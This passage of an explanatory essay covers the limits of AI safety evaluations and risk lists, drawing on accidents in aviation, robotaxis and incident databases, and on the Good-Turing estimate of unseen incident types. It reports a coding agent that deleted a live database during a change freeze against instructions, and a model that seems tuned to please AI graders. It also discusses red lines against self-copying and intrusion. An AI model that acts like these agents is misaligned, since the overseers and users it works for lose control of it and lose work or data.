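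Anthropic, where part of the team worked, cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the team did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

A model can also score higher on alignment and still make a poor impression in use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark of professional work, four times the previous best, according to testers quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers it "pretty misaligned", partly because it seems so good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. That is one commentator's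 judgement, but both observations can be true, because a model may learn to protect personal data without learning to do what its users want in general.

The case for explicit targets is therefore strongest when the measured event is close to the harm itself. If an office agent sends fewer files to strangers in real use, it has leaked less, however its developers achieved that. A chatbot's refusal rate is much further from the harm, so developers can improve it a lot without making an attack any less likely.

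## What a list of named risks leaves out

A system can avoid every risk on a list, in real use as well as in tests, and still cause harm. Engineers sometimes assume otherwise. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), carmakers tend to list the hazards, reduce the risk from each to a reasonable level, and then consider the vehicle safe.

### From avoided risks to a safe system

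That conclusion depends on four further assumptions, each of which has failed in practice: the list is complete, the risks do not interact, avoiding one risk does not worsen another, and the system and its setting have not changed since engineers checked them.

If the only listed risk for an office agent is a leak, an agent that deletes a database without leaking anything still meets every requirement on the list. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues this event and 486 others involving AI agents, and compares the catalogue with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 security tests. The tests cover three of the catalogue's 12 attack surfaces, the parts of a system where trouble can enter. Every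 test begins with an attacker, but the catalogue contains 92 failures in which no attacker took part.

Risks that are minor on their own can combine. A robotaxi that loses its phone connection can usually stop without doing much harm. But when a concert overloaded a phone network, many robotaxis lost contact at the same time and were stranded on a street unrelated to the event. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, when networks may fail just as emergency crews need the roads. Even risks that do not interact add up. If each of 200 hazards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, the chance of at least one death that year is about 2%. The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, does not explicitly require engineers to calculate this total.

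Avoiding one risk can also worsen another. Robotaxis often stop where they are when they cannot handle a situation, which makes a crash less likely but can block the road. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. In another case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped and lost track of the pedestrian, who was underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which is normally the cautious thing to do, and dragged the pedestrian along.

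A subsystem's good record in one setting may not carry over to another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in a new airliner, the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Engineers cannot confirm that a list of risks is complete by examining what is on it. They can look for interactions and trade-offs among the listed risks, although a list of 50 risks contains 1,225 pairs.

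### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies the hazard analysis described earlier, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and Dobbe applies this lesson to AI. An unreliable part does no harm if the rest of the system can cope with its failure, and an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Reversing an engine's thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, so the A320's software allowed it only when both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, opened under the same condition or when the wheels were spinning fast enough. The pilots had tilted the aircraft slightly for an expected crosswind, so one leg touched down about nine seconds before the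 other. Water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning fast enough. The software worked as specified, and the aircraft travelled hundreds of metres along the runway without spoilers or reverse thrust. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited the design features that limited braking.

A test of the software alone would have found no fault. The mistake was to treat weight on both landing gear legs, or fast-spinning wheels, as equivalent to being on the ground, so a condition that protected against one accident contributed to another.

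In *Unsafe at any AUC*, named after a common measure of a model's accuracy (the "area under the curve"), Kroll and colleagues review disasters in several industries. They argue that AI developers repeat an old mistake when they treat benchmark scores and filters as proof that a whole system is safe. They attribute the Chernobyl accident, for example, to interactions between parts that worked as the designers had imagined. Chernobyl is a less clear case than Warsaw, because the reactor's control rods had a dangerous design flaw.

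Kroll and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A longer list of risks would not have helped, so Kroll and colleagues want critics who have protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Their evidence comes from organisations that failed, so it does not show how often others with the same habits avoided disaster.

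### Known and unknown situations

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers dangerous behaviour by cars in which nothing has broken. It classifies driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
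| Known | It follows a lorry in daylight | Low sun blinds its camera |
| Unknown | Nobody foresaw the situation, but the car copes | Nobody foresaw the situation, and the car crashes |

According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard's original contribution is its explicit treatment of situations that are both unknown and dangerous. Engineers evaluate and reduce each known danger. For unknown ones, they must show by statistical testing that the residual risk is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). One common and deadly situation can carry more risk than a thousand rare and harmless ones, so counting situations is not enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate residual risk but no way to measure how many dangerous situations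 exist or how probable they are.

Statistical testing needs a defined population to sample from. For a car, this is its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, such as mapped city streets without snow. Engineers can drive a million miles in those conditions and record how often something unexpected happens. Trains are even easier to test this way because they stay on their tracks. Wiesbrock models the weather, track and signals that an automatic train may encounter, with their probabilities, so that testers can draw complete and representative test sets.

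A general-purpose chatbot has no defined operating domain. A million conversations about homework are little evidence of what happens when someone connects the same model to a laboratory robot. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) concludes that such models have so many possible applications that their risks cannot feasibly be assessed until someone defines the conditions of use. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which for a chatbot would include an attacker's requests for help with a weapon.

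The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) nevertheless lists the standard's approach among those useful for general-purpose AI. This makes sense for products with a narrow use. Engineers can describe the domain of an agent that sorts job applications from one mailbox, even though its model can produce text on any subject. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler systems would serve many safety-critical settings better.

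### Estimating what is missing

Engineers can estimate how much of a domain they have not seen from how often the same kinds of incident recur. Suppose a company has 200 incident reports, and 30 of them describe a kind of incident that appears only once. The Good-Turing rule, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new kind as:

f₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%

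Here n is the number of reports and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove one report at random and treat it as the latest. Its kind is new to the other 199 only if that kind appears once in the full set, which is true of 30 of the 200 reports. At this rate, the company can expect a new kind after about seven more reports.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive the estimate's typical error. For large n, its average squared error is approximately:

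(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

In this formula, f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, and both counts are averages over many possible samples. If f₂ is 15, the typical error is 3.7 percentage points. Under the least favourable mix of kinds, it is about 5.6 points.

These figures assume that the reports are independent draws from an unchanging mix of incidents, and that people agree on which incidents are of the same kind. The rule suits fuzz testing, where a program can generate random inputs independently. *STADS* (2018) uses it there to bound the risk that testers have missed an error.

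Incident reports satisfy these assumptions less well, because several newspapers may cover one event. Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records. If ten of the company's 30 one-off incidents were each reported twice, the estimate would fall to 20 in 210, or 9.5%, even though the duplicates added no new information.

Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, about 1.6% would get through all six. Sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers is more likely to get through than slow harm to a whole society. The 15% is therefore the chance that the next *reported*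 incident will be of a new kind.

The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the incidents. It is 100% if every incident counts as its own kind, and essentially zero if they all count as "AI harm". Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with wearable-sensor data. As they split 14 activities into 78 categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the share of the data in poorly covered categories rose. A practical rule would be to count an incident as a new kind if it calls for a new safeguard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that incident databases use several taxonomies, and that no one has applied any of them to a full database.

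The rule fails when the mix of incidents changes, as it does when a company gives its agent new tools or attackers look for weaknesses that nobody has reported. It also doesn't measure severity. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each category by its consequences, but nobody knows the consequences of a kind of incident that has never happened. Even if the 200 reports contained no one-off incidents and the estimate were zero, that would not rule out a catastrophe with a chance of one in 10,000 per report, because 200 reports would probably not include one.

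### Defining "unsafe" and drawing red lines

In a 2023 essay, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim argued that calling a language model safe was meaningless because there was no agreed standard that it could fail. Manufacturers rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and range of temperatures, so a rod that bends within those limits has failed. Testers could look for known faults in language models, but the models had no such ratings. Manheim's objection applies to developers who might prefer to call a system safe without listing any risks, because the unlisted ones are so hard to measure.

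Readers objected that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard exists. They also pointed out that people recognise many harms without a definition, and that if skilled testers try to make a model do something dangerous and fail, this is some evidence of safety. Manheim agreed that a system can be safe without anyone knowing it, and narrowed the argument to the claim that someone who says a system is safe in a certain respect must be able to say what being unsafe in that respect would mean.

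The narrower version is convincing and is a good reason to name risks, but it also limits what a developer may claim. Verifying that an agent avoids three named risks shows only that it is safe in those three respects.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others have proposed starting with a few clear red lines that no AI system may cross, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Red lines need no bounded domain, because they apply to every use. Unauthorised copying is one of the easier ones to check, because a company can record every transfer of a model's parameters and every copy that it runs. Breaking into a computer is harder to define, because owners sometimes hire people to do it as a security test. An agent would therefore need a list of authorised targets. A red line against helping with biological weapons would depend on what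 counts as real help.

The main worry about a short list is false assurance. Ziosi and colleagues note that taxonomies of AI risks may misleadingly seem complete. The people who write a list may also leave out harms that fall on others. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type before or afterwards for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. These filings are written for investors, so an engineer's hazard list may be more complete, but it is open to the same bias.

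Nobody can show that a list of risks is complete, so the alternative to a partial list is usually no list. Developers can use a partial list to prevent the harms it names, and outsiders can check the system against it. The list becomes dangerous when people treat it as complete, or when work on the listed risks displaces work on others. Developers can reduce the first danger by claiming only that "this agent does not email recruitment files to unlisted addresses" instead of "this agent is safe". They can also add protections that don't depend on naming the risk. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, even if deletion is not on the list.

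### Learning from incidents and checking updates

Incident reports reveal risks that the original list left out. A developer could recreate the Replit deletion as a test, for example, and add it to the requirements for other agents. The reports cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, a generative system acted in 336 records, and 24% of those involved actual harm. The share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records, so the figure depends heavily on who publishes reports.

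Companies alone are a poor source of information about incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and in San Francisco the fire department counted the blocked emergency crews. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), mandatory reporting should provide more complete information, such as under the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents. But the Act's reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public. Other developers can learn from them only if the authorities publish at least what kind of failure occurred.

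Re-approval can catch a new danger before an updated system goes into use, whereas reports come after the harm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned the change and the original assessment covered it.

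A safety case can show which checks to repeat after an update. If the office agent gains a calendar tool, the proof about its mail filter still holds, but engineers must check again that no message can leave without passing through a filter.

The setting can also change without an update. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 requires carmakers to define a process for monitoring their cars on the road. The office agent needs similar monitoring. If the company starts working with outside recruiters, the agent's list of permitted recipients may no longer be right, even though its software hasn't changed. A rule that requires re-approval only after updates would not prompt anyone to check the list.
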